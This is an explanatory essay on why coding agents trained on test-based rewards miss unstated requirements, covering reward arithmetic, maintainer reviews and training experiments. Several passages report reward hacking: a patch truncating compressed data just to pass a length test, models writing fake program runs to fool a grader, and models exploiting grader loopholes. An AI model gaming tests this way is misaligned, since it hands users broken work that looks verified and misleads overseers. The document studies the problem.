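# Why coding models miss problems outside an explicit specification, and what training on tests has to do with it

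## What is a specification gap, and how are coding models trained on tests?

A coding agent is a language model set up to edit software on its own. It receives a request in ordinary language, reads the project's files, changes them and runs programs to check its work. The request seldom includes everything that matters. Someone who reports that dates are wrong on an invoice page probably wants the same fault fixed on the receipt page, and certainly doesn't want the fix to introduce a security hole, but may not write down either. The specification is the request, issue or ticket that tells the agent what to do, together with any written guidelines. The specification gap is the difference between what the person asking needs and what the specification and its tests spell out.

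Human programmers face the same gap and handle it with mixed success. The gap deserves particular attention in coding agents because developers train them largely by running tests on the code the agents write. A test is a small program that runs part of the code and compares the result with an expected one. It checks only what its author thought to include.

### From request to merged change

A language model on its own produces only text. To act on a code base, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and a place to run code. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as essentially a loop. The harness passes the user's input to the model, which generates either a reply or a tool call. After each call, the harness adds the tool's output to the text the model reads, and the model picks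 its next step. The agent in Jain's *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (2026) has only four tools, which are for running shell commands, searching files, viewing and editing files, and declaring the job finished.

The agent works in a repository, which stores a project's files and their change history. Contributors propose a change by opening a pull request, which contains the edits and a description. The pull request often links to an issue, a note reporting the bug or requesting the feature. A maintainer, a person responsible for the code base, reviews the pull request and decides whether to merge it.

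Maintainers check more than whether the code runs. They check that a change is thorough, meaning that it meets the task's implied correctness requirements, such as fixing every instance of a bug. They also check its scope, the limits of what it should touch. These criteria can conflict when the same bug appears in a neighbouring module, because fixing it there counts as thorough in some projects and as overstepping in others, and the issue may not include enough information to tell which applies.

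### Turning a merged pull request into a training task

A merged pull request contains nearly everything needed for a training exercise: a description of the problem, a solution that a maintainer accepted, and often the contributor's tests. Researchers have turned this material into training tasks on a rapidly growing scale. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) offered 2,438 tasks from 11 Python repositories. Little more than a year later, *SWE-Universe* (2026) reported 807,693 tasks in many programming languages, from more than 52,000 repositories. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, also used the paper's method for building tasks in training the model Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

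The pipeline starts from about 33.3 million pull requests opened between 2021 and 2025. Filters remove very large changes and changes without tests, and favor those with a linked issue, which leaves roughly a million. A language model then splits each change into two sets of edits, a test patch that changes the tests and a fix patch that changes the program itself. The pipeline returns the repository to its state before the fix, which brings back the bug.

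Rolling a project back to an earlier state has to include its history, because the record of later changes may contain the fix that the agent is supposed to find. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model also trained on real repository tasks, notes that agents can recover the fix with an ordinary command for listing past changes. The Qwen team therefore removes everything dated after the pull request.

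Next, a building agent installs what the project needs to run and writes a script that returns pass or fail. The script may run the contributor's own tests or, where those are hard to start, new ones the agent writes. Chen and colleagues accept the script only if it fails on the buggy repository and passes once the fix patch is in place. Otherwise, the agent tries again. On a held-out set of pull requests, this loop raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%. A second check rejects scripts that only search the source files for the expected text, because they would tell the buggy and fixed versions apart without running the program.

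The issue becomes the specification, or the pull request's title and description do for 90,571 tasks with no linked issue. The human fix becomes the reference solution, a known good change that others can use to check the task. The tests become hidden tests, which the agent cannot see while it works. Together, these tests form the grader, a general term for whatever decides if work is good. Many papers call it a "verifier" instead.

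The acceptance check shows only that the script can distinguish one broken version of the program from one repaired version, so the script may still accept an inadequate repair that an agent produces. The Qwen Team notes in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that the true intent behind a pull request may rest on offline discussions, project conventions or the maintainer's expectations, and that the extracted instruction keeps only part of it. Some instructions in the team's own collection were only a few words long, and others referred to private Slack conversations that no agent could open. A specification gap can therefore arise before training begins, when a conversation among people who know the project is reduced to an issue and a test script.

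### What a patch earns

The training method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a number as its reward, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. With a test-based reward, the reward is positive if the code passes a set of tests and zero if it does not.

The tests come in two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original repository and must start passing; they check the requested change. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing; they protect what the program could do before. For the invoice bug, a fail-to-pass test might feed in a date and compare the printed result, while hundreds of pass-to-pass tests confirm that totals, addresses and tax still come out right. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, found that pass-to-pass tests far outnumber the others in most tasks of the training set they examined. They also call the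 all-or-nothing reward the standard recipe. If o₁ to oₘ are the results of the m tests, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the reward is their product:

R = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ

A single failure makes the whole product zero.

A model may receive little besides test results during training, as in Jain's account of training the agent DeepSWE-Preview (unrelated to a later benchmark also named DeepSWE). The developers started from the openly available model Qwen3-32B and gave it 4,500 tasks. The reward was 1 if the final patch passed all the selected tests from both groups within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. The model received no demonstrations from a stronger model and no reward for intermediate steps. The resulting agent solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 tasks from Python projects, with a single try at each task.

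The training procedure compares the rewards of several attempts at the same task. DeepSWE-Preview made eight attempts at each task. In Xu and colleagues' version of the calculation, an attempt's credit (its "advantage") is its own reward minus the average reward of the other attempts. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. For each passing attempt, one of the other seven also passed, so its credit is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. Each failing attempt gets 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. In the basic scheme, all the text the model generated during an attempt, from the first file search to the last edit, gets that attempt's credit. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the task in that round. The two passing attempts in the example get the same credit even if only one also repaired the receipt page, as long as no test covers receipts.

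Some training methods don't use the all-or-nothing rule. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed would mostly reward the agent for leaving the program alone, because most tests pass before it does anything. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) instead scores a repository edit by the share of fail-to-pass tests gained, minus the share of pass-to-pass tests broken, plus a bonus for a complete fix that breaks nothing. Submitting no edit incurs a half-point penalty, so a partial fix always scores higher than giving up. Xu and colleagues give more weight to tests that fewer kinds of attempt pass. These schemes change how much each test counts but not what the tests check, so meeting a requirement that no test covers still earns no reward.

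It is harder to tell how far closed commercial models are trained the same way. *The Verification Horizon* describes tasks of this type as a major source of synthetic coding data for the large general-purpose models, but Chen and colleagues note that companies with collections of 10,000 to 100,000 tasks have not disclosed the technical details.

### Stated, implied and incidental behaviour

A patch can pass every test and still be wrong. When a grader accepts wrong or incomplete work, the result is a false positive. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, an audit that found broken requirements in about a third of the test-passing submissions it examined, offer a useful way to say where the errors can hide. They compare three sets of behaviour, which in a well-made task sit one inside the other:

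behaviour the tests check ⊆ behaviour the task requires ⊆ behaviour the reference solution shows

The symbol ⊆ means "lies within". The left inclusion means that the tests check only what the task requires, though they may leave out much of it. The right inclusion means that the reference solution, being correct, does everything the task requires. It usually does other things too, because its author had to settle details that the request left open.

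Passing the tests shows only that a patch is correct in the innermost set, the behavior the tests cover. The patch can still be wrong in the rest of the middle set, which is behavior the task requires but the tests don't cover. Outside the middle set, the patch can differ from the reference solution without being wrong, because the task doesn't require any particular behavior there.

The behaviour of a correct solution falls into three classes. A stated requirement is written in the specification. An implied requirement is one that a competent reader would infer from the specification and the existing code without it being written down. Incidental behaviour is something the reference solution happens to do that the task does not require, such as the exact wording of an error message.

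A model's code can pass the tests while missing a stated requirement. In one case that Yao and colleagues analyze, the task was to make Navidrome, a program for serving a music collection, keep track of the image files belonging to each album. The specification explicitly required a new database column to store their paths, but the only graded test checked that a folder scan picks up the file name of a cover image. The submission, from the model GPT-5.6-sol, collected the file names and added a matching field to the program's album record but never created the database column, so the program could find the images but had nowhere to save their paths. Navidrome's own older tests, which the benchmark does not run, fail on this patch with an error naming the missing column.

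Implied requirements are harder to define precisely, and the idea long predates coding agents. The philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity (1975) holds that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The quality researcher Noriaki Kano and colleagues (1984) described "must-be" features, which customers never mention because they take them for granted. Yao and colleagues cite both to explain why task authors routinely leave out what they expect any reader to infer.

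What seems obvious to a task's author may be impossible for anyone else to infer from the text, and then the fault lies with the prompt. For example, one task asked for a flag in Textual, a toolkit for building text-based interfaces, to show whether a log window is following its newest entries. The request did not define whether the flag should be true when the window is at the end but automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution sets it to false in that case. All 30 submissions that Yao and colleagues examined set it to true, which fits the request just as well. One more sentence in the request would have resolved the ambiguity, so it would be unfair to the models to count such cases as failures of foresight.

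Yao and colleagues treat an unstated requirement as ambiguous if more than half of the models with passing submissions skip it, and they then don't penalise any submission for missing it. The rule is practical, but they acknowledge it is imperfect. Models may recognise a requirement and skip it anyway, since a test-based reward gives no credit for untested behaviour and many harnesses include instructions to make minimal changes. The rule will therefore classify some clear requirements as ambiguous.

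Reward hacking is a separate problem, in which a model scores well on the grader without doing what the requester wanted. In one task that Yao and colleagues describe, a test compared the lengths of two compressed files and required one to be smaller. A submission cut off its compressed data just below the length it had to beat, which passed the test but left an invalid compressed file. An agent that overlooks the receipt page has made an omission, whereas this code exists only to satisfy the comparison, but nobody can distinguish the two from a passing result alone.

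Real tasks don't always fit this neat nesting. Sometimes the tests check for incidental behaviour, so a good patch fails. Sometimes the reference solution falls short of what the task requires, which matters more for implied requirements. Yao and colleagues establish an error with a "witness" test, which checks a requirement of the task, passes on the reference solution and fails on the submission. If the human who wrote the original fix also forgot the receipt page, a test for receipts fails on the reference solution too, and the method discards it. The method can therefore catch an agent's oversight only if the person who wrote the reference solution avoided the same one.

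### The LOG_WARNING task

Some defects do not show up in a program's behaviour. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example from the benchmark that their company, Cognition, built to test whether a maintainer would merge an agent's change. The agent gets a short request to add a helper function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to a C++ program called jsonschema. The function must add the prefix "warning:" to a message and always print to standard error, the output channel for diagnostics. The agent has to use it for every warning in the code base.

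Some of those warnings run over several lines, a case that neither the request nor the accompanying project guidelines mention. The first version below is the accepted way to write a multi-line warning, with the wording simplified. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second.

```cpp
// Accepted by the maintainer
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";

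// Written by Claude Opus 4.8
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

In C++, `std::cerr` is the direct name for standard error. The helper currently writes to that same stream, so both versions produce the same output. However, the second version makes the call site, the place in the code where the program uses the helper, depend on `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr` always being the same stream. If a later contributor changes the helper to write warnings to a file, the accepted version will send the whole message there. The other version will send only the first line to the file and still print the rest on the screen, and somebody will have to search the code base for every warning written that way.

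The benchmark grades submissions with a rubric, a written list of criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet to count as mergeable. One blocker is the idiomatic use of the helper in multi-line warnings, so Claude's version fails even though it prints everything correctly.

No witness test of the kind Yao and colleagues use could catch this, because the submission and the reference solution print the same output. A tester would have to rewrite the helper to send its output elsewhere and then check which lines of output went there. That amounts to testing the program against a change nobody has made yet, which is roughly what a maintainer does in their head when reading a patch.

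The rule about multi-line warnings is an implied requirement: a competent reader could work it out from the request, though not from the program's current output. The request asks the agent to encapsulate all warning logs, and the usual reason to encapsulate something is to let the next person change it in one place. The agent's version does satisfy a literal reading of the request, since every line that begins with "warning:" goes through the helper.

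## Why might rewarding passed tests fail to teach foresight?

A reward based on the program's output is the same for both versions of the multi-line warning, so training does not favour the one that will still work after the helper changes. Critics of test-based rewards generalise from examples like this. They argue that such rewards would not teach a model foresight, the habit of attending to consequences that nobody has written down or tested.

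Some training methods compare several attempts at the same task. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that when correct and incorrect programs both pass the tests, they earn the same reward, so comparing them provides no information about which is correct. Rewards can also fail to distinguish between failed attempts. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Before the Rollout Ends* that one failed attempt may have reproduced the bug and found the responsible module while another browsed unrelated files, yet both score zero.

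### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the model makes eight attempts at the invoice bug and four pass the tests. One of those four also repairs the receipt page, which no test covers. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is 0.5, so each passing attempt gets a credit of +0.5 and each failing one gets −0.5. (The earlier calculation subtracted the average of the other seven attempts instead of all eight, which multiplies every credit by 8/7 but changes nothing else.) The attempt that also repairs the receipt page gets the same credit as each of the other three that pass.

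Giving thorough and narrow repairs equal credit doesn't train the model to prefer either, so the mix may stay near where it started or drift. Three of the four examples that training reinforces are narrow repairs, only because the model already makes them more often.

So far thoroughness has cost nothing, which is unrealistic. An agent that looks for the same bug elsewhere reads more files and runs more commands, and somebody pays for that. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), which describes the training of the company's latest coding model, gives a reward that includes the expense:

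R = S − λC

S is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it did not, C is the attempt's cost, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. Cognition uses a separate λ for each level of effort a user can choose. The company had reason to care about cost because users complained that its previous model, SWE-1.7, explored too much and overthought simple tasks. On Cognition's own benchmark, SWE-1.7 made its first real edit after a median of 48 steps, compared with 18 for SWE-2 at medium effort.

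Suppose the penalty is 0.1 for each ordinary attempt and 0.2 for the thorough one. The average reward then falls to 0.3875, which gives the following credits.

| Attempt | Number | Reward, tests only | Credit | Reward with cost | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, repairs invoices only | 3 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.9 | +0.5125 |
| Passes, repairs receipts too | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.8 | +0.4125 |
| Fails | 4 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4875 |

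The thorough attempt still gets positive credit, so training reinforces it, but less strongly than the narrow ones. The penalty does more damage once the model has mastered the task. If all eight attempts pass and one is thorough, the average reward is 0.8875. The narrow attempts get +0.0125 each and the thorough one gets −0.0875. Under a plain pass/fail reward, this group would teach the model nothing. With the penalty, the attempts' rewards differ only in the size of the penalty, so training discourages the extra work until it gradually disappears.

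A common refinement, which also divides each credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, makes this worse. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) uses this version. In the group where everything passes, the division turns −0.0875 into about −2.6, and the result would be the same if the penalty were a hundred times smaller. Real attempts differ in cost for many other reasons, which would dilute the effect. Cognition also computes its averages differently, weighting them by length, so none of these numbers applies to SWE-2 itself.

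### How often must a test reward care?

The picture changes if some tasks do test the implied requirement. Call their share q, and assume that the model cannot tell which tasks they are and that both kinds of repair pass all the other tests. A narrow repair then earns 0.9 on most tasks but −0.1 on the share q, which averages out at 0.9 − q. A thorough repair earns 0.8 everywhere. Thoroughness pays when

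0.8 > 0.9 − q, that is, when q > 0.1

In this example, at least one task in ten has to include a test for the second code path before training favours looking for it. That threshold equals the extra reward lost by being thorough.

The threshold would often be higher in real work. If the extra searching finds the second fault only half the time, q has to exceed 0.2. Extra edits can also break something. Under the all-or-nothing reward, one broken test reduces the reward to zero, so a 3% chance of breaking an old test raises the threshold from 0.10 to 0.13. That risk remains even if the developer doesn't penalize effort. If the model can guess from the request or the repository which tasks come with a broader test, it can learn to be thorough only on those.

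In the same formula, the threshold is zero when thoroughness carries no penalty and no risk of breaking the code. Even rare tests of the second code path then favor thoroughness, and they can teach a great deal. The claim that test rewards actively remove foresight therefore holds only when thoroughness carries a penalty or a risk and too few tests reward it.

### Proxy rewards in theory

A test result is a measurable stand-in, or proxy, for what the requester wants. *The Verification Horizon* bases its pessimism about proxies on two earlier works. It takes from Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 paper on Goodhart's law the principle that a measure stops being good once somebody optimises for it. It also cites Skalse and colleagues in support of the view that sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective inevitably leads to reward hacking.

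Skalse and colleagues' formal definition fits omission better than the word "hacking" suggests. They call a proxy hackable if some change in behaviour raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. Replacing the thorough repair with a narrow one doesn't change a plain pass/fail reward, so it doesn't meet the definition. If the reward also includes a penalty for extra work, the same change raises the reward by 0.1 and leaves the customer with a broken receipt page. The definition compares only the two rewards, so a model could meet it by doing an honest but minimal job, without searching for a weakness in the tests.

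*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) is the work that deals most directly with what a proxy leaves out. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the proxy counts only J of them (J < L), and the attributes compete for limited resources. The paper proves that if optimisation settles at some point, every uncounted attribute is at its minimum there. If an uncounted attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could score higher by moving some of that attribute's resources to a counted one, so it would not have settled yet.

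The theorem assumes that the proxy always rises when a counted attribute improves. A pass/fail reward stops rising once the tests pass, so it doesn't push the model to drop any care beyond what the tests require. Adding a penalty for resource use does create that pressure, because using fewer resources always raises the score. This matches the worked example, where the danger also comes from the penalty.

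Economists studied this problem earlier, in contracts between employers and workers. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 analysis of jobs in which only some tasks can be measured. Strong incentives on the measurable tasks can worsen work on the others, so an employer may do better by weakening those incentives. For a coding agent, one way to do this would be to use a smaller λ.

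*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses the same framework to argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools. The number of aspects of quality that matter grows with the number of possible tool combinations, while the number of checks engineers write grows at most in proportion to the number of tools, so the share of quality that is checked falls towards zero. The paper assumes the first growth rate as an axiom, and its argument depends on that axiom being true. None of these models predicts how large the loss would be in a real training run.

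### Where foresight could come from anyway

Hidden tests already cover many things that requests don't mention. Few people who report a bug add that the rest of the program should keep working, but the many pass-to-pass tests check this, so q is probably high for this implied requirement. A contributor who fixed both the invoice and the receipt page may also have written a test for each.

Tests cover security much less. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *AuraForge* that existing training sets for coding agents mostly use functional tests for supervision. They ran agents on 347 tasks built from features that had once contained a vulnerability. Of the 2,450 solutions that passed the functional tests, 1,815 were vulnerable, even though the prompts included a security reminder or a more specific hint. A reward based on the functional tests would have been the same for the safe and the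 vulnerable solutions. The researchers picked these tasks for their risk, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary ones. For a design flaw like the one in the `LOG_WARNING()` task, q must be close to zero.

There seems to be no published figure for q in an ordinary training set. The closest evidence is an audit by Rajan, which Zhang cites. In two public collections, between 25% and 28.5% of the audited tasks had tests that accepted at least one wrong solution. The audit shows that gaps are common, but it doesn't measure how often the tests cover an implied requirement.

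If the equal-reward argument is right, models trained on tests should be good at preserving existing behaviour, weaker on security, and weakest on aspects of code structure that running the program cannot reveal.

Another reply is that a model has already seen reviewers' objections in pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, including code reviews, bug reports and security advisories. Rewarding all passing programs equally would not systematically erase what it learned there. Zhang offers some evidence that strong models have this knowledge. Two of them read programs written by a much smaller model, without running them, and tried to tell correct solutions from wrong ones that had passed the tests. GPT-5.6 scored about 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 0.89, where the score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct solution above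 a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5.

The judges did far worse on code from models of their own class. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 on its own mistakes, and MiMo-v2.5-Pro scored 0.64 on its own. They did no better on each other's code, and all four combinations of judge and author scored between 0.59 and 0.64. The models therefore seem to struggle because the mistakes are hard to spot, rather than because they are reluctant to criticise themselves, though Zhang tested only two models this way, on short exercises. Pretraining may supply enough knowledge to catch a beginner's oversights but much less for those a strong model still makes. These scores don't show whether a model applies such knowledge while writing code, and missing context could explain some lapses equally well.

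Good habits might also spread from tested tasks to untested ones. A model that learns to search for every caller of a function because a test once required it may do so everywhere. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found roughly this kind of transfer in *SecureVibe*. They taught the model Qwen 3.5 35B to plan, write and test for security, first by imitation and then with further training. On 78 tasks involving kinds of vulnerability absent from the training data, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 7.7% to 15.4% when the further training used test rewards, and to 19.2% when it used hints. The trained versions also solved between 63.4% and 65.0% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 60.9%, even though its tasks do not ask for security work.

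A habit learned on some problems doesn't automatically carry over to others, though. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on examples of 13 ways to exploit a grader, then giving them problems with 13 new kinds of loophole. Without being told to cheat, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about a quarter of them and Qwen 3 32B fewer than 5%. When told to look for loopholes, both found about 35%. The two models were similarly able to find loopholes, but the habit of exploiting them spread further in GPT-OSS 20B. A habit of carefulness might also spread further in some models than in others.

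Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, compared thirteen current models and found that more capable ones wrote more secure and more maintainable code, but not more efficient code. We would expect this if models that get better at passing tests also learn to take some care over things the tests don't check. But newer models also differ from older ones in size, data and many other ways, so the comparison can't show whether test rewards caused the improvement or the remaining weaknesses.

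### Experiments that change only the reward

To isolate the effect of test rewards, an experimenter has to train the same model on the same tasks under different rewards, then measure something the tests don't cover. Few experimenters have done this. In a review of 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code, Kadam found only 70 that measured any aspect of quality besides the one the technique targeted.

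Zhang's experiment is the most tightly controlled. It uses MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and an extended version that adds about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 exercises, rewarding one group of runs on the original tests and the other on the extra tests. The groups were otherwise the same, each with five runs of 400 training steps. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both groups on 292 exercises that neither had trained on.

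The weak tests did almost no measurable harm. Models trained on the extra tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead of those trained on the weak tests, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74, well inside the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Both groups improved on the untrained model. Yet the weak tests had rewarded bad code. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and judged 47.6% of them to be actually wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as a defective extra test or a time limit.

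Training did not make such programs more common either. They made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, counting the disputed cases. The models already made the same characteristic mistakes before training. Two other small models gave similar results, and the share did not grow in runs twice as long. Zhang concludes that the weak tests failed to correct errors the models already had, rather than teaching them those errors.

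This supports the modest version of the equal-reward argument but not the stronger one, in which training makes models more careless. Zhang's reward had no cost term, so by the reasoning in the worked example we would also expect little change. Replacing three tests with a hundred gained almost nothing, which counts against the idea that better tests will cure the problem. But the models were tiny by current standards, and the exercises were too short for a model to lose track of a bug it had noticed earlier. In competition programming, *CodeContests+* (2025) and *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) both report that training on better tests did raise scores, the first with a 32-billion-parameter model. Those scores still measure whether a program gives the right output on a contest problem, so they are weak evidence about foresight.

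Egashira and colleagues show that a faulty grader can do much more harm than Zhang saw. They trained small models on sums with decimals and planted errors in the grader. Random errors slowed training, but the models ended at about the same level as with accurate grading. Systematic errors did more damage. In one version, the grader accepted any answer close enough to the true one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost every attempt earned full reward, and the models stopped improving before they reached the level achieved with accurate grading. In another version, the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python". The models learned to write out fake program runs with made-up results, and their accuracy collapsed.

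A missing test resembles the systematic kind of error, since a patch that ignores receipts passes every time. The closest match is the grader that accepted approximate answers, where the models learned to be roughly right and had no incentive to be more accurate. However, the planted errors followed one simple rule that a model could learn quickly, whereas Zhang's wrong programs were varied (the 55 wrong answers to the most error-prone exercise were all different), so training has no single trick to reinforce.

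EleutherAI found similar evidence when it tried to provoke reward hacking by training Qwen 3 models on coding problems with deliberately exploitable graders. Hacking emerged very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked for it. Many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the tests were too thin to catch. Training therefore rewarded oversights from the start, without the models first having to learn to game the graders.

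Only one of these experiments tracks a quality that had no effect on the reward. In *RLPF*, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 programming tasks, each with a simple baseline program for comparing speed. They rewarded one version only for correct output and another also for faster code, then tested both on 306 new tasks.

| Training | Correct programs | Of these, no faster than the baseline |
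|---|---|---|
| None | 34 (11.1%) | 9 (26.5%) |
| Reward for correctness only | 153 (50.0%) | 56 (36.6%) |
| Reward for correctness and speed | 167 (54.6%) | 25 (15.0%) |

After training on correctness alone, a larger share of the model's correct programs were slow, as the argument predicts. This is weak evidence, because only nine of the 34 correct programs were slow before training, and with so few programs chance could easily produce the difference. The trained model also solved harder tasks, on which the baseline may be more difficult to beat. And the number of programs that were both correct and faster than the baseline rose from 25 to 97, even though training did not reward speed.

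Comparing the two trained versions gives stronger evidence. They solved a similar number of tasks, but the one trained without a reward for speed produced more than twice as many slow programs. Jing and colleagues trained each version only once, so part of the gap may be due to chance. Speed is also easier to measure than most of what a reviewer looks for, and a task's wording may suggest that the program should be fast, whereas a bug report doesn't suggest looking for the same fault elsewhere.

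No one appears to have run the experiment that would settle whether test rewards cause models' lack of foresight. Researchers would train one capable model on ordinary repository tasks, rewarding only passed functional tests, once with a penalty for effort and once without. Reviewers would then check the code it wrote before and after training for second code paths, security holes and fragile design. *SecureVibe* comes close, but none of its model versions was trained by reinforcement learning on functional tests alone. For now, the claim that test rewards cause this lack of foresight rests mostly on inference from how the rewards are calculated.

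## How much test-passing code do reviewers turn down?

In March 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which maintainers reviewed agents' patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. It found that maintainers would reject roughly half of these patches, even after adjusting for inconsistent reviewing. The models in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025. Two later benchmarks grade newer models on criteria written by maintainers and other experienced engineers, and the best models still lose a large share of the marks.

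### A blind review with a human baseline

Four maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the maintainers were from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one was from Sphinx, which builds documentation, and one was from pytest, which runs tests. They worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each change or asked for more work. METR did not tell them who or what had written it.

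Some of the rules favoured the agents. The researchers deleted stray debugging files and asked reviewers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones. Reviewers also could not use their projects' automated checks, which no longer ran on such old versions of the code, but they knew that the patches had passed a set of tests.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own past decisions. To estimate how much this matters, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted only about 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that 100% means doing as well as the human patches.

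Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, 60 of its patches pass the tests, and maintainers accept 34. The unadjusted gap is 26 points. Dividing 34% by 0.68, the share of human patches that maintainers accept, gives 50% and reduces the gap to 10 points. The test score stays at 60% because every human patch passes the tests.

In the real data, the average gap between the share of the agents' attempts that passed the tests and the share good enough to merge was 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. Together, these figures imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and about 23% were good enough to merge, which the adjustment raises to 33%. Reviewers therefore turned down about six in ten of the test-passing patches, or a little over four in ten after the adjustment.

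The adjustment is less exact than it looks because it rests on only 47 human patches. Sampling error could put the true acceptance rate for human patches anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and the adjusted gap would then lie between about 16 and 30 points. The published margin of error is narrower because it leaves out this uncertainty. Reviewers may also have recognised some human patches from their own projects and judged them more leniently, which would make the agents look worse by comparison. But the gap is too large for either problem to explain fully.

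The gap varied by project: 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it is impossible to tell whether the project has higher standards or that person does.

It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but when METR included only models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR regards this as weak evidence that the gap is growing.

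OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model the company tested had memorised material from the benchmark, including original human fixes. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the gap between the test score and the merge rate. It should narrow the gap, because an agent that remembers the human fix will submit something a maintainer has already approved.

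METR's researchers do not claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. The researchers also used only one harness, and they think better prompting could resolve many of the reviewers' complaints.

### What the reviewers objected to

Reviewers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch failed on core functionality (it didn't resolve the issue or had bugs), broke other code, or fell short on code quality, for example by being verbose or ignoring the project's standards. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that many rejections concerned functional errors rather than style.

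The reasons for rejection changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had more patches accepted, but reviewers also found more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. Claude 4 Opus had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due to code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in that area.

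Each of these labels could cover both a consequence the agent should have foreseen and a different kind of fault, as the invented examples in the table below illustrate.

| Reason for rejection | Missed consequence | Other fault |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The receipt page still has the invoice page's bug | The invoice date is still wrong |
| Breaks other code | A monthly report can't read the new date format | A careless edit damages an unrelated file |
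| Code quality | Warnings will split up if somebody redirects the helper's output | A variable name ignores the project's style |

The second row comes closest to a pure failure of foresight. All these patches had passed the tests that protect existing behaviour, so any damage the reviewers found must have been to something those tests didn't cover. The last row is the most mixed, because Claude's version of the multi-line warning would count as a code quality problem even though the objection to it is about what will happen later.

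The reviewers also estimated how far each patch had progressed towards being mergeable, which helps show how much their decisions depended on taste. Counting every patch rated above 80% as a success reduces the unadjusted gap from 34.9 to 23.8 points. About a third of the gap therefore comes from patches that reviewers considered nearly ready, where personal preference could easily have decided the outcome, and the rest comes from patches that needed more work.

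By the same arithmetic, about 41% of the agents' test-passing patches fell short of that mark, compared with about 15% of the human ones. Some of this may still be taste, since reviewers can also give a low rating to an approach they dislike, but small quibbles can't account for most of the gap.

In an earlier, much smaller study, METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its attempts passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's own researchers, rather than the maintainers, then examined 15 of the pull requests and judged none of them ready to merge.

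Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation and three had formatting or similar problems. Two had other quality faults, such as brittle or verbose code, and one got the core function wrong. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. A checklist would catch most of these faults, and large projects tend to have written rules about them. The faults are weak evidence about whether the agent could foresee a consequence that nobody had mentioned.

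### FrontierCode and the cost of failing one criterion

In FrontierCode, the source of the multi-line warning example, maintainers write down in advance what would make a change unacceptable. Others can then apply that standard to any number of patches, whereas a reviewer's verdict applies to only one.

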